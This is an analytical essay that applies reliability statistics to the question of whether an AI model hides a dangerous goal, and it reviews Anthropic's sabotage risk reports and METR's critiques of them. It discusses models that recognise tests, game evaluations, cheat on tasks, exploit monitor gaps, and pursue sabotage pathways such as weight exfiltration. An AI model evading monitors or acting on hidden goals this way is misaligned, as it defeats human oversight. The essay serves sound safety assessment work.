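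If the question is whether the model has a hidden goal, the tasks may therefore contribute nothing. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) found the worst prior for this kind of question, to get a probability of perfection for a bound for pairs of safety channels. In one case, the assessor is 90% sure that a system is perfect and 5% sure that its pfd is above one in 1,000. After 100,000 failure-free tests, belief in perfection may be only 94.7%. The tests have ruled out a pfd above one in 1,000, but the remaining 5% of the original belief might all be on failure rates too small for any test to reveal.

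Zhao and colleagues thought that few reasonable people would hold such an odd prior. When they allowed only smooth, single-peaked priors from one standard family, the same tests raised belief in perfection to about 99.9%. They argued from experience with similar software, where nobody would expect the pfd to be some particular tiny number. This argument is less convincing for a hidden goal, because a model waiting for a rare opportunity would have a tiny rate of harmful acts for a reason. An assessor worried about scheming can't rule that out as unnatural.

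### Whether the tasks represent real use

All of this assumes that the 10,000 tasks are a random sample of what the model will do after release. Reliability engineers call the distribution of those later tasks the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, point out that ordinary AI benchmarks don't follow one, since researchers design them to compare models on fixed questions. Their method, a relative of CBI, weights each kind of task by how often users ask for it and uses a set of priors to produce a range of answers.

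OpenAI gets realistic tasks more directly, by taking recent conversations with an older model, removing that model's reply and having the new model write another. Counting the bad replies gives an estimate of how often they will occur after release, which the company can later compare with the real rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), these estimates had smaller errors than assuming the previous model's rate would hold in 8 of 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half.

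This is close to what CBI needs, but past conversations can't include circumstances a new model will be the first to meet. If a hidden goal would cause harm only when the model gets new powers or a certain event occurs, the replayed conversations may never trigger that harm.

The reviewers must also recognise every harmful act. If they notice only half, the 10,000 tasks count as 5,000, and the bound doubles to 3.8 per million.

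### Models that recognise a test

Conventional software can recognise a test only if someone has programmed it to, but an AI model can sometimes recognise one without being programmed to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked frontier models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use, and they performed well above chance. On some benchmarks, three of the models gave an average probability above 83% that the transcript was a test.

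A model's recognition that it is being tested matters if it changes the model's behaviour. According to the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model recognised many of Anthropic's alignment tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

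However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. An assessor therefore can't assume that a model that notices tests will also game them.

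Counting such remarks won't settle the matter either. Heidari and colleagues trained probes on the activations of six open models, and the probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of this awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

CBI can be used to calculate how much the evidence would weaken if a model recognised tests. If a model with a hidden goal recognises some share of the tasks as tests and behaves well on all of those, only the remaining tasks provide evidence.

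| Tasks recognised as tests | Tasks that count | Bound before the check, per million | Bound after a clean check, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 19 | 9 |
| 99% | 100 | 190 | 88 |
| All | 0 | 50,000 | 23,600 |

In the last row the bound equals the prior doubt, as the formula *x* + *y* − *xy* gives when *y* is zero, so the developer's 10,000 tasks have not improved the bound at all.

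A fairly small suspicion of complete recognition has nearly the same effect. Suppose the assessor thinks that one in ten models with a hidden goal would recognise every test. That is 5 of the 1,000 models, and all 5 get through the tasks. In the worst case they do harm on every real task, so the bound is 5 in about 970, or 0.5%. This is some 2,700 times higher than 1.9 per million. (A model that bad would give itself away soon after release, but perhaps not soon enough.)

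How much the interpretability check lowers the bound now depends again on whether it misses the same models as the tests, which didn't matter while the tasks were a fair sample. If it catches 54% of the 5, as it does of the others, the bound falls by about half, to about 0.24%. If models that can recognise every test can also evade the check, all 5 pass it and the bound stays at 0.5%.

Interpretability might help more by making the tests realistic. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations, which made it behave during a test as it did with real users. If the developer could do this reliably, so that the model recognised none of the tasks as tests instead of 90% of them, the bound would fall tenfold, whereas a clean check only halves it. But Hua and colleagues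 knew what behaviour they had trained into the model, so the developer would have to show that the adjustment also works when the hidden behaviour is unknown.

Realistic tasks are another remedy. In OpenAI's study, models showed signs of noticing a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real ones, and much more often in traditional evaluations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, suggest that outside assessors, who can't see a company's private data, could use public chat records instead.

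### Tests that aren't independent

The formulas also assume that tasks are independent, so that success on one doesn't make success on the next more likely. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider this reasonable when every task starts in a new session. They say the assumption fails for agents that carry memory or the results of earlier actions from one task to the next, and that these agents need a different kind of model.

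Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, analysed the case where an assessor is unsure whether tests are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the pfd and the probability that one failure is followed by another. If the second is higher than the first, failures cluster, and so do successes. The assessor states a probability that the tests are correlated in this way, and the strength of the correlation comes from the worst-case prior.

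In their examples, the assessors put a 5% probability on positive correlation. As failure-free tests accumulate, conservative confidence that the pfd is below one in 10,000 at first rises almost as fast as it would with independent tests. The rise then slows, and confidence peaks and falls towards zero, even though no test has failed.

The cause is the extreme case in which all tests share one outcome. A system with a pfd slightly worse than one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or ten million. An imperfect system would be unlikely to pass a long run of independent tests, so as the run grows, it gradually becomes the more likely explanation that the tests were too easy or that the reviewers were missing failures. A model that recognises the test setting and behaves well throughout would produce the same pattern.

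A belief in fault-freeness prevents the collapse, because a fault-free system also explains endless success. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that confidence then rises towards a ceiling:

*P* / [*P* + (1 − *b*)*φ*]

Here *b* is the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out, and *φ* is the prior probability of positive correlation. If the developer is 95% confident that the system is fault-free and assigns a 1% probability to positive correlation, confidence that the rate of harmful acts is below one in 10,000 can't exceed 99.0%, even after unlimited tasks. A clean interpretability check would raise this limit to 99.5% if it catches its usual 54% of cases with positive correlation.

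### Machine learning and the claim of fault-freeness

Salako and Zhao's 2023 paper also covers self-driving cars, where a failure is a fatal event in a mile of driving. They don't allow any belief that the software is fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complex task. Instead, their assessor has some confidence that the developers met a target of one fatal event in ten billion miles. The assessor wants to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, who has about one fatal event in 100 million miles.

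If perfection is ruled out, failure-free driving eventually undermines confidence, as before. A few isolated failures can help in the long run, because a failure with successes on either side shows that the outcomes aren't perfectly correlated. Confidence can then grow towards certainty, although this takes many more miles.

The developer's claim of fault-freeness is narrower than the one Salako and Zhao reject because it concerns only one hazard. A model may well have no hidden goal even if it makes plenty of mistakes. The narrower claim also limits the bound of 0.9 per million to harm from hidden goals.

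Suppose the developer wants to cover the same harmful acts whatever their cause, and believes that a model without a hidden goal commits them on at most one task in 100,000. Then *y* is 10 per million, which the earlier approximation adds to the bound. The total is 11.9 per million before the check and 10.9 after it. The clean result now reduces the bound by only 8%, because it provides no evidence about ordinary mistakes.

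Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish reliability from security, which has to consider a malicious opponent. Reliability theory can assume that a system encounters the inputs that trigger its faults by chance. But a model with a hidden goal might choose when to fail, in which case its failure rate in testing isn't a fixed property that more testing will reveal.

### A general solution

Researchers solved the early CBI problems one at a time, each with its own proof. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, November 2025) gives a general solution for predicting future success. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into any number of intervals and assigns a probability to each. The tests may include failures, and the prediction may cover any number of future demands.

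The worst prior puts all of each interval's probability at a single point. When there are no failures in the tests, one of these points is at a critical rate, and each of the others is at the end of its interval nearest that rate. Strigini and Povyakalo's result is the special case with a probability of fault-freeness and one interval for everything else. For the developer's 10,000 tasks, Salako and Muhammad's equations give a critical rate of about 1.02 in 10,000, which agrees with the direct calculation.

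With the general solution, an assessor can calculate how much an additional belief changes the bound. Suppose the developer can also defend the view that four out of five hidden goals would lead to harm on more than one task in 1,000. Models with those goals would almost never complete 10,000 tasks without causing harm, so the bound before the interpretability check falls from 1.9 to about 0.4 per million. This belief lowers the bound more than the check does, but someone worried about a patient, careful model would dispute it.

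Conservative assumptions can greatly increase the testing required. Salako and Muhammad compare a conventional assessor, who treats every probability of failure on demand (pfd) as equally likely, with a conservative one, who accepts only a three-interval summary of the same prior. To claim about 99% confidence in surviving the next 46 demands, the conventional assessor needs 4,602 failure-free tests and the conservative assessor needs 46,861.

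If an assessor has stated only Strigini and Povyakalo's single belief, a probability that the system is fault-free, one failure leaves no useful claim, because it disproves fault-freeness and the worst remaining possibility is a system that nearly always fails. An assessor who has also stated enough beliefs about the non-zero failure rates can still claim something. That is useful for most software, but a developer shouldn't want to keep a claim when the failure is a confirmed act in service of a hidden goal. One such act proves that the hazard exists, and the sensible response is to withdraw the model.

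### The belief that the assessor does state

CBI uses the worst case for everything the assessor leaves unspecified, but it accepts the assessor's stated beliefs as given. If the developer's prior belief should have been 80% instead of 95%, the bound before the check should have been 8.5 per million instead of 1.9. For a sceptic whose prior belief is 50%, the bound is 28 per million before the check and 15 per million after a clean one.

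For conventional software, Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for such a belief. An organisation may have a record of similar products that turned out to be fault-free, or its verification may be known to catch a high percentage of faults. They admit that neither is ever certain, since a past product that never failed may still have had a fault. AI developers are in a weaker position because they have few past models they can count as free of hidden goals, and no naturally occurring examples of such goals on which to measure their checks.

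A developer might prefer to argue from the previous model, which has been in use for months without a known harmful act. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied this argument for conventional systems in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. If the old system's pfd is *p*, and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse, the new system's chance of failure can be as high as 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*. This is *x* + *y* − *xy* again, where *x* is the doubt about the comparison, 1 − *c*, and *y* is *p*. At 95% confidence the bound is at least 5%, however good the old model was. Littlewood and colleagues also show that using the old system's distribution as a prior for the new one can be too optimistic even when the new one is certainly better.

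The 97.6% figure is also weak because it relies on a guess that the check has 60% coverage. Assuming the worst about the rate of harmful acts but using a best guess for coverage would be inconsistent. An assessor who can defend only a minimum of 30% coverage should use a miss rate of 73%, which makes the bound after a clean check 1.4 per million. If the assessor cannot defend any minimum, the check again does not lower the bound, which stays at 1.9 per million.

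## Possible perfection and why a known gap forfeits it

A developer who relies on two layers of protection has to state how often both fail together, and the layers' separate failure rates aren't enough to determine that. Software reliability theory allows one exception, when the second layer might have no faults.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant. Its primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that this much software was free of faults. Its secondary system is much simpler, being hard-wired, and doesn't depend on software. Either system can shut the reactor down. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how an assessor can use the possibility that the simpler system has no design faults.

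### The two channels

Engineers call each system a channel. A demand is an occasion when the reactor must shut down, and the arrangement fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. The assessor describes channel A, the complicated one, by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), and channel B, the simple one, by its probability of non-perfection (pnp). The pnp is the probability that the channel has any fault that could ever make it fail in its intended use. Like fault-freeness in conservative Bayesian inference, perfection covers only the failures that matter for safety.

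A pnp of 0.1 is a much stronger claim than a pfd of 0.1. If B's pfd is 0.1, it fails on a tenth of demands, and those could include every demand on which A fails. If its pnp is 0.1, there is a 90% chance that it never fails. Littlewood and Rushby suggest picturing all the programs that the same development process might have produced for this job. A pnp of 0.1 means that one in ten of them would have a fault.

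### Deriving the bound

Suppose that A has a pfd of 0.001 and B has a pnp of 0.1.

1. The system is safe on every demand that A handles correctly, so only A's failures matter.
2. If B is perfect, it handles those demands too. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Nobody knows how an imperfect B would perform on the demands that defeat A. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails on all of them.
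4. B either has a fault or doesn't, whichever demand arrives. If the assessor already knows that the pnp is 0.1, seeing A fail on one demand doesn't change it.
5. The probability that A fails and B is imperfect is therefore 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001.

In general:

system pfd ≤ pfd of A × pnp of B

Ten imaginary plants show the same thing. Each plant faces 1,000 demands and has its own version of B, and one of the ten versions has a fault. A fails once at each plant, so it fails ten times in total. The nine perfect versions of B handle nine of those failures, so the system fails at most once in 10,000 demands.

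Step 4 would be wrong for two ordinary channels, because a failure of A suggests that the demand was difficult, and B is also more likely to fail on a difficult demand. Difficulty doesn't matter here, because a perfect B never fails and step 3 already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

That assumption is harsh, but software can be this bad. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect certain to cause the loss of the mission.

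### Dependence in the assessor's beliefs

The derivation treats the pfd and the pnp as known. An assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs are probably linked. An assessor who sees A fail often in tests may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would be a reason to doubt B as well.

Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements well or badly. If well, A's pfd is 0.0002 and B's pnp is 0.02. If badly, they are 0.0018 and 0.18. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.1, whose product is 0.0001. The products in the two cases are 0.000004 and 0.000324, which average 0.000164, so multiplying the averages would understate the bound by almost 40%.

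Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a separate probability, *C*, for faults common to both channels:

system pfd ≤ *C* + pfd of A × pnp of B

They suggest 0.00001 for *C*, following a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. With a pfd of 0.001 and a pnp of 0.01, the total is about 0.00002, and half of it comes from *C*. A 2005 incident shows why *C* can't be zero. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe, despite plenty of fuel in other tanks, because a faulty computer's commands never reached the fuel pumps. An independent device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. The same misconception about when a fuel computer counts as healthy had affected both the fuel control and the warnings.

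In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) avoid estimating *C* by asking the assessor for separate beliefs about each channel and assuming the worst about how those beliefs are linked. Their simplest rule is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 0.001, and 90% confident that B's pnp is below 0.1, can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 0.0001.

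If a decision needs a single probability of failure, the result is much worse, because the same beliefs give a bound of about 5% on the chance of failure at the next demand. In the worst case, the 5% doubt about A and half of the doubt about B apply to the same situation, in which A always fails and B is imperfect. The assessor can lower the bound by ruling out extreme values. If they are certain that A's pfd is at most 0.01 and B's pnp is at most 0.5, the bound falls to about 0.0004.

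### An interpretability monitor as the second channel

The developer in the running example can now apply the bound to two monitors. Here, a demand is a model with a hidden dangerous goal, and the developer withdraws the model if either monitor raises an alarm. Channel A is the behavioural monitor, with a pfd of 30%, and channel B is the interpretability monitor.

If the interpretability monitor had only a 10% chance of having any gap, the two monitors together would miss at most 3% of hidden goals. But the developer knows it has a gap, because 40% of hidden goals take forms it can't detect. Its pnp is therefore 1, and the bound is 30% × 1, or 30%. The behavioural monitor achieves that by itself, so adding the interpretability monitor doesn't lower the bound.

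| What the developer knows about the second monitor | pnp | Bound on hidden goals that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance that it has any gap | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 10% chance that it has any gap | 0.1 | 3% |
| It certainly misses one hidden goal in a million | 1 | 30% |
| It certainly misses 46% of hidden goals | 1 | 30% |

The third row looks absurd, because a monitor that misses one goal in a million would hardly need any help. The result arises because the bound depends only on the probability that a gap exists, not on the gap's size. An assessor who knew the miss rate in the third row would use that rate instead of the bound.

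Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, proves that if B fails even once in testing, its probability of perfection drops to zero and the system is only as reliable as A, even if A handled the demand correctly. An assessor who records only failures of the whole system would count that demand as a success and become more confident. For the developer, the equivalent is a planted goal that the interpretability monitor misses and the behavioural monitor catches. Interpretability tools have already missed many planted flaws, and a developer could disregard those misses only by showing that such flaws can't occur in use.

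Popov also found that the model breaks down on favourable evidence. If A fails once and B catches the failure, the calculation implies that B is certainly perfect, because under step 3 an imperfect B would have failed along with A. A developer whose interpretability monitor caught one goal that the behavioural monitor had missed would have to conclude that it catches every goal. This is a serious limitation here, since catching what the other monitor missed is the best evidence that an interpretability monitor is useful. Popov calls the model brittle and doubts that it suits practical assessment. At the least, an assessor should use step 3 only to set a bound and should not update on it as if it were a real belief.

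### Why Bayes' rule gives the same check a factor of two

Under Bayes' rule, a clean result from the same check divides the odds of a hidden goal by 2.17. Both answers are correct because Bayes' rule and the bound are used for different questions.

The developer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far one clean result should change a belief about one model. This requires only the share of dangerous models that pass, which is 46% on average over all the forms a hidden goal might take. The bound is for working out what the developer can guarantee with two monitors when nobody knows how their misses overlap. Such a guarantee has to allow for the possibility that every hidden goal the behavioural monitor misses also gets past the interpretability monitor.

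The disagreement disappears if the developer uses Bayes' rule to answer the second question. After a clean behavioural audit, the check contributes its full factor of 2.17 if the two tests' misses are independent, and nothing if it misses everything the audit missed. A developer who claims the full factor after a clean audit is therefore assuming independence. The 30% is also only an upper limit on the joint miss rate, so it still holds if the actual rate is 13.8%.

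### Restricting the claim to one class of failures

A monitor with gaps overall might still be complete for some narrower class of hidden goals. Bertolino and Strigini consider a claim of perfection plausible if it concerns only specific kinds of failure and a formal proof rules those out. Their example is deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever.

Suppose that 60% of hidden goals belong to such a class and that the monitor has a 10% chance of having any gap within it. The behavioural monitor has to deal with the other 40% alone. If it misses 30% of goals both inside and outside the class, the bound is:

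0.60 × 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 13.8%

This calculation gives 13.8%, as multiplying the two miss rates did, but it doesn't assume that the monitors' misses are independent. It does require separate miss rates for the behavioural monitor inside and outside the class. If all that monitor's misses fell outside the class, the bound would be 30% again.

The monitor in the running example wouldn't qualify even for this narrower claim. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it certainly misses a tenth of the goals it could in principle detect. Its pnp within the class is therefore still 1, rather than the 0.1 that a 10% chance of missing any goals would give.

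To make the restricted claim, a developer would first have to define the class without referring to the monitor, since "goals that the probe detects" would be circular. They would then need a proof, or something close to one, that every goal in the class triggers an alarm. Bertolino and Strigini would also want statistics on how often similar proofs had failed to reveal defects, and in 1998 they found that nobody was collecting them. Littlewood and Rushby think a pnp between 0.01 and 0.0001 is credible for thoroughly verified software, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

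Proving that a simple probe's code is correct would not establish the claim the developer needs, which is about hidden goals. The probe may seem a good candidate for perfection because it only computes a weighted sum of activations and compares it with a threshold, and engineers could probably prove that its code does this correctly.

Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the difference with American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the aircraft treated implausible data, including any roll rate above 40 degrees per second, as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked exactly as specified and triggered a reset, which blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

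That was a false alarm, but a monitor can miss a real problem for the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby argue that how well a measured property indicates the event of interest varies from one demand to another, so it is a matter of reliability, not perfection. The link between a pattern of activations and a hidden goal varies in the same way. Neither probes nor sparse autoencoders come with a proof that every goal in a stated class must produce a pattern they would detect.

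### Quasi-perfection

Developers could also settle for a monitor that almost never fails. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) calls a channel quasi-perfect if its pfd is at most a very small number, ε. The assessor chooses ε so that the channel would probably never fail in its working life. A reactor protection system might face 100 demands in 50 years, and an ε of 0.0001 gives it a 99% chance of handling all of them.

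Let *q* be the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. If B is quasi-perfect, the system fails on at most a share ε of demands, because it can't fail more often than B does. Otherwise, the worst case is again that the system fails whenever A does. Therefore:

system pfd ≤ ε(1 − *q*) + pfd of A × *q*

The formula doesn't multiply ε by A's pfd, because B's few failures might all occur on demands where A also fails. If the developer expects the monitors to face ten models with hidden goals and wants a 99% chance of catching all ten, ε should be about 0.001. With *q* at 10%, the two monitors would miss at most 3.1% of hidden goals, barely more than the 3% for a monitor with a 10% chance of being imperfect.

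Quasi-perfection has the advantage that long testing can support it. No number of successful tests can distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails once in a trillion demands, but both are quasi-perfect. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, ε is one in a million and the assessor is 95% confident that at least 90% of the programs from this development process would be perfect.

| Demands without a failure | Highest probability that B isn't perfect | Highest probability that B isn't quasi-perfect |
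|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 2.8% | 0.0001% |

The example still relies on a belief that the channel might be completely perfect. Zhao and colleagues point out that without this belief, the tests would not raise confidence in quasi-perfection. The worst-case prior could then put the acceptable programs exactly at ε and most of the others just above it, where no realistic test could tell them apart. The same problem applies to a monitor with a known gap, however small, because it cannot be completely perfect.

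The developer could measure the miss rate directly, but to show that it is at most 0.1%, the monitor would have to detect about 3,000 realistic hidden goals without a miss, and nobody has such goals to test it on. The monitor's actual miss rate is 46%, which is 460 times that limit. Raising ε to 0.46 would make the monitor quasi-perfect by definition, but it would also raise the bound to 46%, which is worse than using the behavioural monitor alone. Even the probe for cyber misuse that caught 93.1% of harmful passages missed 69 times as many as an ε of 0.001 allows.

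### Credit for a monitor that is certainly imperfect

A developer can give up on perfection and state a belief about dependence instead. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, ask how strongly an assessor doubts that two channels' failures are "not worse than independent". If the doubt is *d* and A is the better channel, then:

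system pfd ≤ (1 − *d*) × pfd of A × pfd of B + *d* × pfd of A

The developer's two monitors miss at most 15.4% of hidden goals if the doubt *d* is 10%, and at most 21.9% if it is 50%. The interpretability monitor earns some credit in both cases, but the developer has to defend the choice of *d*. Littlewood and Povyakalo found only one data point for software, from Knight and Leveson's missile launch programs. In 139 of 162 pairs of programs, tests found no significant evidence that failures were worse than independent, which suggests a doubt of about 14%. Littlewood and Povyakalo warn that those programs were not comparable to real safety systems. The programs are even less comparable to AI monitors.

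The developer could also use the interpretability monitor as channel A, since the original bound doesn't require A to be perfect. Channel B would then need to be much simpler, such as a gate that blocks every action not on a short list. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the gate has any fault. On its own, it lets through at most 10% of attempted harmful acts. If the interpretability monitor misses 46% of those acts, the two together let through at most 4.6%. The monitor again lowers the bound by a factor of 2.17, despite its known gap.

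This depends on step 4 of the derivation, which assumes that a fault in B has no effect on which demands arise. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor because a reactor doesn't search for faults in its protection system. A model with a hidden goal might find a fault in the gate and exploit it only in ways that the interpretability monitor can't detect. The monitor would then miss more than 46% of the acts that get past the gate, and if it missed all of them, the monitor would again get no credit.

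## What frontier AI risk assessments do in practice

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of risk assessments in which it weighs interpretability alongside other evidence. The assessments include many measured detection rates, but Anthropic combines the evidence by written argument and states the overall risk in words, such as "very low".

### The pilot report

Anthropic (2025) began with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means misaligned actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. It then examined nine pathways to catastrophe,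 such as tampering with safety research, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

In this assessment, Anthropic made no significant use of interpretability tools, which read the model's internals, and relied on behavioural tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models. It expected interpretability tools to give firmer assurance later, especially against models that deliberately undermine their own evaluations. Anthropic also gave no probability, because it didn't think anyone understood the pathways well enough to agree on a precise one.

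METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot with access to unpublished material. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion but found the relative importance of the evidence unclear. METR wanted Anthropic to state which findings were critical, so that readers would know what would change the conclusion. It also thought Anthropic might be overstating what its trials on model organisms showed. The flaws planted in those models were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was little evidence that an audit would find a rare or sophisticated one.

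METR's questions also exposed a weak assumption about the model's written reasoning. Much of the case depended on reading this reasoning, which is less informative if training has taught the model to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

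### Opus 4.6 and an estimate in words

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 uses interpretability as part of its evidence. Researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation of the model's internals, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated tools. Anthropic judged it "likely, though not certain" that this work would have caught misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It did not think the work was likely to catch goals active only in contexts the researchers hadn't studied.

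These two judgements are unusually candid and amount to a rough statement of coverage and sensitivity, but they are hard to use because the wording fits a wide range of probabilities. Assuming no false alarms, a clean result divides the odds of a broadly active goal by 2.5 if "likely, though not certain" means a 60% chance of detection, and by 20 if it means 95%, an eightfold difference.

The estimate for narrower goals matters just as much. Suppose, for illustration, that the investigation would catch 80% of broad goals and 20% of narrow ones, and that a hidden goal is equally likely to be of either kind. It would then catch half of all hidden goals, and a clean result would only halve the odds that the model has one. That is close to the factor of 2.17 in the running example. However, the investigation was strongest at detecting broad, consistent goals, which Anthropic considers more dangerous.

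Anthropic looked for agreement among several kinds of evidence rather than resting its conclusion on this work. It compared the situation to judging people, since neuroscience can't yet rule out deception in a person either. The evidence included the model's training, its measured abilities, its similarity to earlier models and the results of behavioural tests.

The report uses numbers mostly as thresholds that would reopen its argument if crossed. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic wrote that a score above 60% would clearly be a reason for concern about a later model. It would also doubt its case if fewer than 25 technical staff could see what a model was doing in a risky setting. Anthropic can set such thresholds without estimating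 the probability of a catastrophe.

### METR's doubts about the Opus 4.6 evidence

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again accepted the overall conclusion, but with more reservations. Anthropic had claimed, partly on the basis of the interpretability estimate, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment. METR found the combined evidence for this claim unconvincing and recorded its agreement as "Uncertain".

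METR raised no particular objection to the interpretability work. Its main worry was that the model could recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them. It also listed misbehaviour that made it suspect the assessment had missed more. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor did, though the procedures weren't identical. METR concluded that the assessment wasn't sensitive enough to give strong assurance on three of the eight pathways in the report.

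METR also complains that Anthropic never specified what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would be incompatible with dangerous goals. This complaint is close to the reasoning behind Bayes' rule, because without such a specification nobody can judge how surprising the observed results would be if the model did have those goals, and so how strongly the results count against that possibility.

METR also thought Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff believed the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five of the 16 had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

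METR added that it would have been less confident in the low overall risk if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have this evidence when it decided to release the model. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication. METR reports that the process led it to reword only one minor point, and it hopes to limit such powers to redactions in future.

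### Mythos Preview: the chance of an attempt and the chance of success

In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic divided the risk into the chance that the model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Evidence about the model's goals bears on the first, and evidence about monitoring and security bears on the second. This matches the distinction between a check used as evidence and a check used as a barrier.

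Interpretability counts as evidence in these assessments but has little weight of its own. Anthropic took some reassurance from what it called the "limited" white-box investigation (study of the internals) of its recent models, but did not rate that work separately.

Anthropic made more specific use of the model's internals to check its behavioural tests. Researchers suppressed internal representations connected with being tested, then repeated a range of evaluations. Some misbehaviour became modestly more common, particularly cooperation with misuse, but there was little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic treated this as some evidence that the model wasn't behaving well only because it was being tested. It acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that was doing this, and that it hadn't used the method in its most realistic tests.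 To guard against such a model, it relied mainly on data from real use inside the company.

For each pathway, Anthropic graded the factors that reduce the risk as weak, moderate or strong. The two reports have six pathways in common.

| Pathway | Lack of propensity, Opus 4.6 | Lack of propensity, Mythos Preview | Monitoring, Opus 4.6 | Monitoring, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread deliberate underperformance on safety research | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
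| Targeted undermining of safety research | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Backdoors in code | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying its weights to an outside server | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Running unmonitored inside the company | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Weak |

No grade improved between the reports, and five got worse. Anthropic again rated the overall risk "very low", but higher than for previous models. The grades show the direction of change, but Anthropic gives no rule for combining them into a total. For underperformance on safety research, it lists two moderate factors and two weak ones. If each moderate factor halves the risk and each weak one removes a fifth of it, the four together reduce it about sixfold. If each moderate factor reduces the risk tenfold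 and each weak one halves it, the reduction is 400-fold. Both calculations assume that the factors work independently.

The two halves of the risk share an assumption as well. Anthropic used its tests of covert abilities, such as keeping secrets, to argue both that its assessment would have noticed dangerous goals and that its monitors would notice dangerous acts. Suppose there is a 90% chance that those tests are right, in which case the chance of an attempt is 1% and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 5%. If the tests are wrong, the figures are 10% and 60%. The averages are 1.9% and 10.5%, whose product is 0.2%. The true combined risk is about 0.65%, more than three times higher, because attempts are most likely in the cases where they would also be most likely to succeed. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic doesn't multiply any such figures itself.)

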